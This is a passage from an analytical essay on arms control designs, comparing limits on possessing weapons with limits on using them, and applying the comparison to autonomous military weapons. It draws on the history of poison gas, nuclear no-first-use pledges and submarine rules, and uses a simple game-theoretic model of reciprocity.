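# Restricting the use of weapons or the weapons themselves: two designs for arms control, and how they apply to military AI

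## The stages at which a weapon can be restricted

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of attempts from antiquity to the present, uses the term broadly. An agreement may restrict research, development, production, fielding or use, and it may cover a whole weapon, one of its features, one way of using it, or its delivery vehicle. Many agreements are treaties, others are political understandings with no legal force, and a few are unwritten. In the 1970s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from neutron bombs without signing an agreement.

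Arms control agreements of any kind are rare. Rivals need them most when trust is low, and the openness that would reassure a rival can also show it where to attack.

A government that fears a particular weapon can try to keep armed forces from having it, or it can accept that they have it and try to govern when, where, how and against whom they use it. States forbade the use of poison gas in war in 1925, and in 1993 they also forbade making and keeping it. Governments now face the same choice over weapons that pick their own targets, since they agreed in Geneva in November 2026 to spend two years working on rules for them. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that those rules could end up binding or optional.

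### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Scharre and Lamberth group arms control measures by the stage of a weapon's life at which each applies.

Treaties and other agreements restrict weapons at several stages, starting with the knowledge and material needed to make them. At this first stage, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear arms, while leaving nuclear power open to everyone. The next stage is testing, where the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear test explosions in the air, in space and under water. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then bans the development, manufacture and storage of germ weapons. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 agreed to restrict sales of conventional weapons and their parts. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 covers deployment, forbidding states to place nuclear weapons on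 the ocean floor. At the last stage, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of gas and bacterial weapons.

A *capability limit* bans developing, producing, holding or transferring a weapon, or restricts how many a state may have or what technical features the weapon may have. A *deployment limit* restricts where a state may station a weapon in peacetime, or how ready for use the weapon may be. A *use limit* restricts or bans the use of a weapon but leaves states free to own it.

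*How to control?*, a chapter from an online course on arms control, separates capability limits that cap the number of weapons from those that restrict their properties. On this view, a total ban is a numerical cap of zero. New START, the US–Russian treaty whose term ran to February 2026, capped each side at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 restricted a property, range, by banning ground-launched missiles that could fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

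Deployment limits fall somewhere between the two designs. The state keeps its weapon, as it would under a use limit, but the rule governs where the weapon may be located and applies in peacetime, so a rival may be able to detect a breach before the weapon is used. Their weakness is the choice of places they tend to cover. In 1983, the lawyer Jordan Paust listed the places that treaties had closed to nuclear weapons (Antarctica, orbit, the moon, the deep seabed and Latin America) and observed that nearly every city on earth lay outside them. A plausible explanation, from Scharre and Lamberth, is that states have kept weapons out of new domains only where the line was clear and crossing it had little military value.

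The stage of a weapon's life that a rule restricts is separate from when states adopt the rule. In 1995 governments banned the use of lasers built to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded one. The rule came early, but it applied to use, the last stage of a weapon's life. *How to control?* uses the term "preventive arms control" for cases where states act before production and deployment, and counts only one surviving agreement of this kind, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter journal version of their survey, list several more, including those on blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. The longer list seems more useful here because a weapon is hard to give up once an army depends on it, and in those cases no army did yet.

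### Complete and conditional limits

A rule on use can be total or partial, and people often confuse this distinction with the one between using a weapon and having it. A *complete use ban* forbids using the weapon against anyone in any circumstances, while a *conditional use limit* forbids only some targets, places or manners of use. Paust, in *Controlling Prohibited Weapons and the Illegal Use of Permitted Weapons*, draws the usual legal distinction between weapons that the law condemns in all circumstances and unlawful uses of otherwise lawful weapons.

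Paust's examples come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols each deal with a type of weapon. Its expert group now discusses autonomous weapons. Protocol I forbids all use of weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect, such as slivers of glass. Protocol III restricts the use of incendiary weapons. An army may use them against an enemy position in open country, but may not use them against civilians or drop them from the air on a military target inside a town.

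Protocol I prohibits only the use of weapons with undetectable fragments, so a state could stockpile them without breaching it. Lawyers describe these weapons as outlawed entirely, but that is accurate only for their use on the battlefield.

This matters when people draw lessons from history. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans have mostly held and that rules permitting some uses have mostly not, and their successes include exploding bullets, blinding lasers, chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. But the 1868 declaration on exploding bullets forbade only their use, while the conventions on germ weapons and landmines forbid possession as well. So the finding concerns how many exceptions a rule has. It doesn't show that taking weapons away works better than restricting their use, though it is easy to read it like that. (Scharre and Lamberth make a separate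 argument for taking them away: armies would have found it easier to hold back from gas, submarine and bombing campaigns if they had gone to war without the means in their inventories.)

A *no-first-use pledge* is a promise not to use a weapon unless an opponent uses it first. The Geneva Protocol became close to such a pledge when Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another state broke it. Such a pledge depends on *reciprocity*, which means that each side keeps to the limit because the other does and would respond to a violation in kind.

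*International humanitarian law* (IHL), the law of armed conflict, underlies all of these restrictions and applies to every weapon, including those that no treaty names. It obliges fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions before and during an attack. It works rather like a conditional limit on the use of every weapon. Paust thought that enforcing these general principles mattered more than writing new bans weapon by weapon, because technology quickly makes a specific ban obsolete, but he accepted that specific treaties could complement the principles.

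### What the definitions let through

One treaty can contain several of these rules. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids producing, stockpiling, transferring and using antipersonnel mines, so it is both a capability limit and a complete use ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids making and keeping chemical weapons, but it places a conditional use limit on tear gas and other riot control agents. States may own these agents for police to use on crowds, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare.

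A ban on possession also depends on how the treaty defines the weapon, and negotiators can put exceptions in the definition that would never be accepted in the main prohibition. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never under any circumstances to use antipersonnel mines, but the definition covers only mines meant to be set off by a person. It excludes anti-vehicle mines, even those fitted with a device that explodes when someone tries to move them, which can also kill people.

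The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter bomblets over a wide area, where those that fail to explode can maim people for years. Despite the ban, members may keep a munition with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, is built to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms both to destroy and to deactivate itself. Scharre and Lamberth report that Australia made sure the final text would exempt one of its own artillery shells, which releases two anti-tank submunitions. They rather admire the arrangement, because states can more easily unite behind "no cluster munitions" than "some cluster munitions, but not all", even though the members actually agreed to the second.

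The exempted bomblets detect and engage their own targets, which makes them very similar to autonomous weapons. One disarmament treaty therefore exempts a kind of weapon that campaigners now want another treaty to restrict.

### Autonomous weapons and their software

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The ICRC (2026) adds that the user cannot determine in advance exactly what the weapon will strike. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person switches the weapon on, its sensors then measure things like heat, shape, movement or a radar signature, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised description of a target.

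That description is usually called a "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a group that works on weapons law, defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and notes that no such system can function without one.

A weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence. A landmine qualifies, and its target profile is anything that steps on it. So do sensor-fused munitions, which include the bomblets exempt from the cluster munitions treaty, certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until a target appears), and the guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. A drone that only flies itself does not qualify, nor does a program that suggests targets to an officer. Mines aside, armed forces have been fairly careful so far. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles,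 radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can step in. The ICRC worries about the trend towards swarms, AI-driven targeting, and a wider range of targets and situations.

A mine's target profile is built into its fuse, but a modern drone's is code, which creates a problem for arms control. Two drones from the same production line can have the same airframe, camera, chip and warhead, and both can find a tank in a video feed. On one, the software marks the tank and waits for an operator to approve the strike, while on the other it strikes without waiting. Nobody could tell the two apart by photographing or weighing them. Scharre and Lamberth note that a "smart" weapon may look the same as a "dumb" one, and that an observer may be able to see the sensors but not the algorithm. The owner can also turn either drone into the other with a software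 update.

Some weapons already in service have an autonomous mode, so the same gun can be an autonomous weapon on one setting and an ordinary one on another. Negotiators drafting a capability limit have to decide whether a state that owns such a gun possesses an autonomous weapon. They can avoid that question with a use limit that forbids the autonomous setting.

The life-cycle scheme also fits software poorly, because it suits weapons whose stages take time and leave physical traces, such as a test range, a factory or a depot. Code can go from development to deployment without leaving any of these. *How to control?* adds that autonomous functions are intangible and nobody can count them, so a cap on their number would be meaningless. The danger for any capability limit is *breakout*, a move from compliance to a usable banned capability. How dangerous this is depends on how fast a state can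 make that move compared with how fast others can detect it and respond. Lamberth and Scharre observe that updating software is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant.

Proposed rules for autonomous weapons therefore tend to centre on *human control*, meaning the human judgement they would require over targets and effects. The Geneva draft's phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This need not mean that a person fires every shot. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* discusses three types of control that the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute set out in 2020. The first is limits on how the weapon may operate, including the type of target. The same article suggests that engineers may need to build autonomous systems to run at human speed, so that a person has time to intervene. This condition on use also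 affects how the weapon is built, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of the two arms control designs.

Which design suits a weapon like this depends on what armed forces will accept and what outsiders can check. A state that values a weapon can refuse to sign, or sign and keep the weapon anyway. Checking whether another party is keeping to a rule is called *verification*, and it may involve inspectors, satellites or ordinary spying. With nuclear missiles, the limit that was easier to verify was harder for armies to accept. A cap on numbers denied them something they wanted, but a satellite could count the launchers. Armies gave up little in peacetime by making a promise about targets, and nobody could test that promise until war came. When the banned feature is code, there are no launchers to count, so a capability limit may restrict an army just as much while giving its rivals much less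 assurance.

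## Keeping a weapon but promising not to use it, or not to use it first

A state that keeps a weapon and promises not to use it can break the promise at any point in a war, and no court or police force will stop it. Such rules have to be self-enforcing, as Morrow argues in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). Each side follows them only while it thinks it is better off doing so than breaking them, given what it expects the enemy to do. States at war are already attacking each other, so almost the only further penalty they can threaten is to fight more brutally. Game theorists have a standard method for working out when that threat is enough to prevent a breach.

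### When restraint pays

Imagine two armed states in a long war that runs in rounds. In each round, each state either complies with a limit on some weapon or breaches it. A state gets R for a round in which both comply and P for a round in which both breach. If it breaches while the other complies, it gets T. The payoffs run T > R > P. With gas, for instance, a surprise attack on unprepared troops is worth more to the attacker than mutual restraint, and mutual restraint is worth more than a war in which both armies have to fight in masks. (There is a fourth payoff, for complying while the enemy breaches. It is the worst of the four, but it drops out of the calculation.)

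The states care about the future, but less than about the present. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives the next round relative to this one. A government that expects to fall next month has a low d.

A breach may also go unnoticed. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that a state must be able to tell cooperation from defection to reward one and punish the other. Let q be the chance per round that the victim detects a breach, and suppose that detection ends restraint, leaving both sides with P in every later round.

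A breach gains T − R at once. If the victim detects it, the breacher loses R − P in every round after that, and with discounting those losses add up to d(R − P)/(1 − d). Multiplying by q gives the expected loss. Compliance pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which works out as:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. At d = 0.8, the threshold is q = 0.25. A state that complies forever gets a total of 15. A single breach brings 5 now, followed by a future worth 5 if the breach is detected, which has a one-in-four chance, or 15 if it is not. After discounting, the expected total is also 15, so compliance is the better choice if detection is any more likely. At d = 0.5, the threshold is q = 1, so the state has to be certain that the enemy will catch it. If d is below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough to make compliance worthwhile.

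This leaves out a good deal. For one thing, armies make mistakes about each other. Morrow (2014) points to the "noise" that individual soldiers create when they break rules on their own account, and an enemy may also see a breach where there was none. Let e be the chance per round that a state which is complying sets off a false alarm that ends restraint. The condition then becomes:

q ≥ e + (1 − d(1 − e))(T − R) / (d(R − P))

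False alarms make restraint less valuable, because it will probably collapse anyway, and they shrink the difference between what happens to a state that cheats and what happens to one that complies. If the evidence looks the same whether or not a state cheats, q equals e, and the state has no reason to comply, however much it cares about the future.

The table gives the lowest chance of detection at which complying is better than cheating, first with the payoffs above, then with a larger payoff for cheating, and then with the original payoffs and a 5% false alarm rate.

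| Discount factor d | T = 5 | T = 9 | T = 5, with e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | impossible | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | impossible | impossible |

The model also assumes that the victim can retaliate in kind. If it can't, the attacker loses very little by being detected, because its later payoff stays near T instead of falling to P. If that later payoff is at least R, compliance isn't worthwhile at any value of q.

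Some statistical evidence supports the general idea. Morrow compiled a dataset of wars between states from 1899 to 1991, split each war into pairs of enemies, and scored how well each country complied in nine areas of the laws of war. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review in New Rambler Review, he found that when both enemies had ratified a treaty, they were more likely to hold back, but also more likely to answer violations with violations once restraint failed. One would expect both results if states were reciprocating. But states choose which treaties to ratify, and some that complied may have intended to do so anyway. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) found that ratification was associated with better compliance among democracies but not among other states.

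### Gas from 1899 to the Geneva Protocol

Poison gas is probably the best historical test of this approach, because for most of the twentieth century states could keep it but were not supposed to use it. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles designed to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Nobody had yet developed such a projectile, and Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much. According to *Persistent Fire*, a book from the US National Defense University Press, the declaration applied only in wars between its members and lapsed if a non-member joined either side.

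In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the trenches near Ypres. The Hague ban on gas covered only projectiles, which Scharre and Lamberth treat as a loophole. It was a weak defense, since the Hague conferences had also banned "poison or poisoned weapons". German officials argued that gas was no more cruel than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

Under the model, a plainer reason for the breach may be that T looked enormous. According to Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the German army doubted the value of gas until it was persuaded that gas would break the stalemate in the trenches. Gas did not break the stalemate, and Britain was using chlorine itself by September. Both sides kept using gas against each other until the armistice.

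Price and Tannenwald describe how, after the war, chemical firms in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win protective tariffs, and gas warfare departments did the same to avoid being shut down. Opponents of gas repeated these claims, and the resulting alarm put a ban back on the agenda. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a treaty that included a ban, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its submarine provisions, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

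Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, recounts that the League of Nations had already considered restricting the weapon itself, but a League commission of military officers rejected the idea in 1920. The officers thought that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani replied, in effect, that a ban on use was hopeless without a ban on manufacture, and that manufacture would be harder to stop for gas than for guns. Delegates were beginning to notice that many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses, a difficulty that now comes up with software too.

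States signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it took effect in February 1928. Its members agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders concludes from those words that the Protocol worked as a contract, so a victim of gas could lawfully reply with gas, and that it did not protect colonies, insurgents or states outside the contract.

Many governments attached reservations to the Geneva Protocol that brought it close to a no-first-use pledge. France's reservation of 1926 freed France from its obligations towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. The Protocol also had no means of verification, according to *Geneva Protocol*, a summary of the treaty by the US security nonprofit NTI. Most states have since withdrawn their reservations, because the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons require them "never under any circumstances" to use these weapons, whatever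 an enemy does.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Britain and Germany exchanged promises in 1939 not to use gas first. Both had gas and expected a gas war. Surprise favoured the attacker, which tempted each side to use gas first. Neither used it on the other's forces in nearly six years of war.

Legro's account of wartime accidents is the most useful evidence on how this worked. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. Poland was an ally of Britain and France, and under France's own reservation an ally's breach was enough to end the obligation. German commanders decided that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using it as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 the German army received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers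 had mustard gas wounds. The army conceded that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen and did not pursue the matter.

The Allies behaved in much the same way. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari in Italy and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought in case they needed to retaliate. Gas got into the water and drifted over the town. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. Allied commanders censored the medical reports, and when they realised they could not keep the secret, they drafted a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. At Anzio, a German shell set off chemical munitions in an Allied depot and the cloud moved towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him.

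British commanders were also willing to overlook deliberate use. In 1942 they had reports that left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but they chose to ignore the reports because British retaliation might bring gas attacks on India. That year Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would retaliate if Germany used gas on Soviet troops. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who had no way to check a Soviet claim of a German gas attack.

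In the model, one detected breach ends restraint for good, but here both sides kept finding reasons not to notice breaches. That protects restraint against false alarms, but it also lowers q, so it should have made cheating more attractive. Restraint held anyway, which suggests that neither army thought it had much to gain from gas.

Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed force's beliefs about the right way to fight. British army officers remembered gas as a nuisance that had brought civilian chemists and special companies onto their battlefield. The Royal Air Force did not want to carry gas in place of high explosive and incendiary bombs. The German army had built its doctrine around fast movement, and gas slowed movement and clogged supply lines. Commanders played down incidents involving weapons that did not suit their way of fighting and played up those involving weapons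 that did. For example, the Royal Air Force believed in bombing, and when a stray German raid on London killed four people, Britain responded by bombing Berlin.

Legro tests his theory and three rival theories on seven episodes of gas, submarine and air warfare, and his matches the outcome in all seven. The sample is small, and he did the scoring himself. Still, fear of retaliation alone does not easily explain the difference between gas and bombing, because the same two governments had reason to fear retaliation in both cases.

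Others doubt that there was much restraint to explain. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, argues that gas doesn't work within the tactics of modern armies. Scharre and Lamberth disagree. They argue that even the threat of gas forces enemy troops into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot, and they think far more states would use gas if only military value counted. Legro's later *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000) gives several reasons for Germany's restraint that have nothing to do with principle. Germany's newest agents were not yet in deliverable form when war began, it was winning without them, and later it ran short of raw materials. Legro adds that fear of Allied retaliation weighed heavily at least on the armed forces.

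Price and Tannenwald favour a taboo as the explanation for why gas was not used. They ask why fear of retaliation should have stopped governments from using gas when it did not stop them from firebombing. They also list wars in which one side did not use gas even though it had little retaliation to fear, including Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Their most striking case is the Pacific, where American troops faced Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. Gas would have been very effective there, and in their judgement there was no threat of retaliation. On their account, decades of treaties and public disgust had established that civilised states did not use gas on one another, and this kept armies from treating it as a normal weapon.

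President Roosevelt publicly ruled out first use of gas in 1943, but many American soldiers were willing to use it. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii, in which up to 91% supported using gas on Japan. That figure combines 24% who would have started a gas war and 67% who wanted gas only in retaliation, which is roughly the position that France had written into its reservation. Japan had already used gas in China. According to Bernstein, in *Poison Gas*, Generals George Marshall and Douglas MacArthur also wanted to use it by 1945. So revulsion in the ranks or at the top of the army wasn't what stopped the United States.

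One prediction of the simple model clearly failed. In the spring of 1945 the German government had no future to protect, so its discount factor d was close to zero, and the model predicts that it would have tried anything. Instead, although transport was desperately short, the army moved its gas stocks out of the enemy's path so that no incident could give the Allies a pretext. It even proposed telling the Allies where the depots were, but Hitler refused. Perhaps the officers who would have had to carry out a gas attack expected to outlive the regime, and so had a higher discount factor than the government did.

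### Use on people who could not reply

Where gas was used between 1918 and 2013, the victims usually had none. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Japan used it in China, and Wakabayashi has published a file on the subject that US military intelligence had assembled by November 1941. Iraq used it on Iran in the 1980s, and Syria's government used it in a civil war, a kind of conflict that the Protocol does not implicitly cover. Germany was careful with gas on the battlefield but murdered prisoners with it in its death camps. The model predicts this pattern when the victim can't make the attacker worse off.

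Outsiders could in principle punish violators instead, but their record is poor. In *Outlaw Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2010), Perkovich and Acton recall that the major powers did practically nothing when Iraq gassed Iranian troops, and they think this helped to motivate Iran's secret work towards a nuclear weapons capability. The response to Syria was stronger. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), Price notes that a gas attack there that year moved the United States and others to act, when more than 100,000 earlier conventional casualties had not.

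Price reads these breaches as signs that the taboo survives. Germany defended gas openly in 1915. Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war, and even then said that it supported the general rule against it. In Syria, he wrote in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), both sides denied responsibility, and the outcry strengthened the norm. His argument is partly persuasive, since governments rarely lie about things they could admit without consequence, but the taboo did not protect the people who were attacked.

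Fear of reprisal therefore explains fairly well who became a target. It explains less well why the strong so often spared the weak, and the taboo and the habits of armies seem to have contributed to that restraint. In practice, these influences are hard to separate from reciprocity. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that soldiers follow humanitarian rules partly because they want others to see them as lawful, and that this too is a form of reciprocity, even where legal texts deny that the rules depend on it.

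### Nuclear no-first-use pledges

Perkovich and Acton observe that as long as some states still had nuclear weapons, a ban on using them would amount to a no-first-use pledge, because a state that broke the ban would presumably free others to retaliate. Three nuclear powers have made such a pledge explicitly: China when it first tested a bomb in 1964, the Soviet Union in 1982, and India after its 1998 tests. India's 2003 doctrine, however, retains the option of nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack.

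Everyone would notice if a state broke a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but a surprise strike might destroy the forces that were supposed to punish it. A rival therefore has to judge beforehand whether the state would keep its pledge even if it were losing a war, and the state's own statements are poor evidence of that.

The Soviet pledge proved to be a weak assurance. After German reunification, researchers searching East German military files found Warsaw Pact plans and exercises that included early nuclear strikes on Western Europe, some before any nuclear use by NATO. The forces had practised what the Soviet government had promised not to do, though this does not show that it had decided to break its promise, since armies also plan for things they hope to avoid. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

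A state can make its promise about use more believable by also limiting how it deploys its weapons. Forces meant only for retaliation have to survive an attack, but they do not have to launch quickly, so a state can store its warheads away from its missiles. A first strike then takes hours or days of preparation, and a satellite or a spy may notice the convoys and crews. The rival gets some warning and the attacker loses some of the value of surprise, so in the model q goes up and T comes down.

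India kept its warheads and delivery systems apart for decades, but that seems to be changing. In January 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12 of India's about 190 warheads as deployed, the first Indian warheads it had ever classed that way. India TV News, in *India deploys 12 warheads in big shift in nuclear weapons policy* (2026), called this a massive departure from the old practice. China's deployed warheads rose from 24 to 34 over the year, as The Pioneer reported in *India deployed nuclear warheads, claims SIPRI* (2026). SIPRI thinks both countries may now occasionally keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. Both deploy far fewer than the United States and Russia, which each deploy roughly 1,800.

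Deploying the weapons does not contradict the pledge either. Submarines are the surest way to hit back after a surprise attack, and a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads. But when warheads are already fitted to missiles, a rival gets no warning from seeing them fitted, so it has to rely more on the promise.

The United States has never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, in large part because of its allies. It keeps the option for extreme circumstances that threaten its vital interests or those of its allies, as Zhao explains in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026). Countries such as Japan and South Korea rely on that option to deter both conventional and nuclear attacks. When the Obama administration considered a no-first-use pledge in 2016, Japan and several other allies objected. Officials also worried that an ally might build its own nuclear weapons if it lost confidence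 in American protection. Supporters of a pledge reply that a threat to start a nuclear war on behalf of another country was never very credible, and that it gives rivals a reason to fear a first strike and to arm against it.

Zhao's account of China and the United States suggests that a pledge from one side does little to reduce distrust. Chinese analysts see American policy as preparation for fighting and winning a nuclear war. American strategists tend to expect that Beijing, facing defeat in a conventional war, would threaten nuclear escalation despite its pledge, and China's unexplained build-up has worried them further. Perkovich and Acton report another objection from several experts. If nuclear use were illegal but the weapons remained, a leader who hinted at using them in a crisis, or quietly raised their readiness, could set off the escalation that the rule was meant to prevent.

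Both Asian pledges still stood in late 2026. In October, India told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was willing to put its commitment into a multilateral legal agreement, according to The Indian Awaaz's *India Reiterates Offer to Make Its Nuclear No-First-Use Commitment* (2026). Its delegate also called for states to take nuclear weapons off alert and keep decisions on their use under human control. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that American policy is moving in a different direction. Zhao sees little prospect of an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing soon.

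### Could a no-first-use pledge cover autonomous weapons?

No government or campaign group seems to have proposed a no-first-use pledge for autonomous weapons. China has come closest. The Nation Thailand reports that it supports a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. By Perkovich and Acton's reasoning, such a ban would work as a no-first-use pledge among states that kept the weapons. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* commits signatories not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons, but the signatories are companies and individuals, mostly from the technology world, and the pledge has no exception for retaliation. What follows is therefore reasoning from the cases above.

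"First use" is hard to define for autonomous weapons, because armed forces have used landmines and ships' anti-missile guns, which both fit the ICRC's definition of such weapons, for decades. A pledge would have to mean first use in a particular war, and it would have to exempt some systems, because no navy will wait for its enemy to use such weapons before switching on its own missile defences. An exemption for weapons that protect a ship, base or vehicle from incoming munitions seems workable. It is harder to decide whether to exempt a gun that shoots down drones but can also hit a crewed helicopter, or a loitering munition that hunts for air defence radars, which its owner will also call a defensive weapon.

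Negotiators would also have to say what counts as use. A drone might take off with an autonomous mode that nobody has switched on. Another might lose its radio link mid-attack and carry on towards a target that an operator chose a minute earlier. A third might lose the link and then pick a different target. Only the third clearly fits the definition, and all three could be the same model of drone on the same mission. Scharre and Lamberth remark that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas". This is especially dangerous in a no-first-use pledge, because a disputed incident gives the other side permission to retaliate.

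Attribution is also a problem, because the victim has to work out both who attacked and whether a person approved the strike. Identifying the attacker is already hard with cheap drones that many countries and armed groups use. Mustard gas leaves blisters, and the German army could count twelve men who had them. But a strike that a machine chose leaves the same crater as one that an operator approved, and the record of who approved it is on the attacker's computers. This is the case in which q and e are nearly equal. If observers would blame a machine for one strike in five whether or not a machine was responsible, a state that kept its promise would face the same risk of retaliation as one that broke it.

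Some evidence could distinguish drones that choose their own targets from drones controlled by operators. If an army jams every radio link in an area and enemy drones still find and hit moving vehicles, operators are probably not choosing the targets. Radio jamming doesn't block commands sent through fibre-optic cables, though, so the army would have to rule those out.

An autonomous weapon could cause the first breach without anyone having ordered it, through a software fault or a misidentified target. In the Second World War, restraint on gas survived worse incidents because commanders wanted to believe they were accidental, and at Anzio because one commander could get a message to the other. A pledge on autonomous weapons would need that kind of channel, and probably an agreed period for explanations before any retaliation. States could accept such a delay more easily when the first blow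 is a single drone strike than when it might be a nuclear one.

Storing targeting software separately from drones in peacetime is less useful than storing nuclear warheads separately from missiles, because a state could load the software quickly and secretly. If autonomy depended on a separate physical part, such as a processor kept in guarded depots, inspectors would at least have something to count. Armies would dislike storing these processors, because they also want them for navigation and for spotting targets that a human then approves.

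Legro's argument about military culture gives the most reason to doubt that such a pledge would hold. The armies of 1939 saw gas as an unwelcome extra, but drones are becoming central to how armies fight, and letting them choose targets solves the problem of jamming, which commanders face every day. On his account, an army that relies on a weapon in this way will treat an ambiguous incident as an excuse to use it.

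The history of the taboo is more encouraging, though the taboo works slowly. The delegates of 1899 agreed to a ban they thought trivial, and armies broke it within sixteen years, but it still became the precedent for the rules that followed. A weak pledge on autonomous weapons might be worth having for that reason alone, if it drew a line soldiers could remember. The most likely candidate is a promise not to be the first to use them to attack people. Apart from mines, armed forces have so far mostly aimed autonomous weapons at objects, so most forces could make this promise without giving up anything they now do. The promise would not solve the problem of proof, and the line between people and objects is less clear than it sounds, because vehicles usually have people in them.

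## Limits on targets, places and manner of use

A promise not to use autonomous weapons on people would be a conditional use limit, and many older rules of war have the same form. Armed forces keep the weapon, train with it and take it into battle, but governments allow only some uses. For example, they may permit attacks on warships but not merchant ships, or on a factory but not the streets around it. Each side has to keep its own forces within the limit, watch whether the enemy is doing the same, and judge whether any enemy violation was deliberate.

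Obeying such limits is harder than not using a weapon at all. Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments could keep gas in central stockpiles during the Second World War. But bombers and submarines were out on operations, where junior officers decided what to attack, and a crew that got lost could violate a limit unintentionally.

### Submarines and merchant ships

The rules for attacking merchant ships are older than the submarine. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to order a merchant ship to stop and then search it. If the warship found contraband, it could seize the cargo and even the ship as a "prize". In some circumstances it could sink the ship, but only after getting the crew to safety. Navies could therefore cut off an enemy's supplies while treating the sailors who carried them as noncombatants.

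A cruiser could do all this without much danger to itself. A submarine had to surface to give the warning, which removed its main protection, and a merchant ship could then ram it or open fire. It also had no room for another ship's crew. A 1932 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute described the manoeuvre. A merchant ship that sighted a submarine on the horizon would probably get away, so the submarine had to approach unseen and surface close ahead of it. The captain then had a few minutes to signal the ship to stop while keeping it within torpedo range. If the ship obeyed, the captain still had nowhere safe to put the people on board, so sinking it would be illegal.

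The German navy nevertheless followed the rules at the start of the First World War. Its submarines mainly attacked warships, and the few times they stopped a merchant ship, they fired a warning shot, searched the ship and saw to the crew's safety before sinking it.

British policy made it dangerous for a German captain to surface and give a lawful warning. Britain had started arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive. The British ambassador assured the United States that these ships would never fire first. But their instructions were to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and to open fire on one that was obviously chasing them, even if it had not yet attacked. Britain also told merchant crews to ram submarines on the surface.

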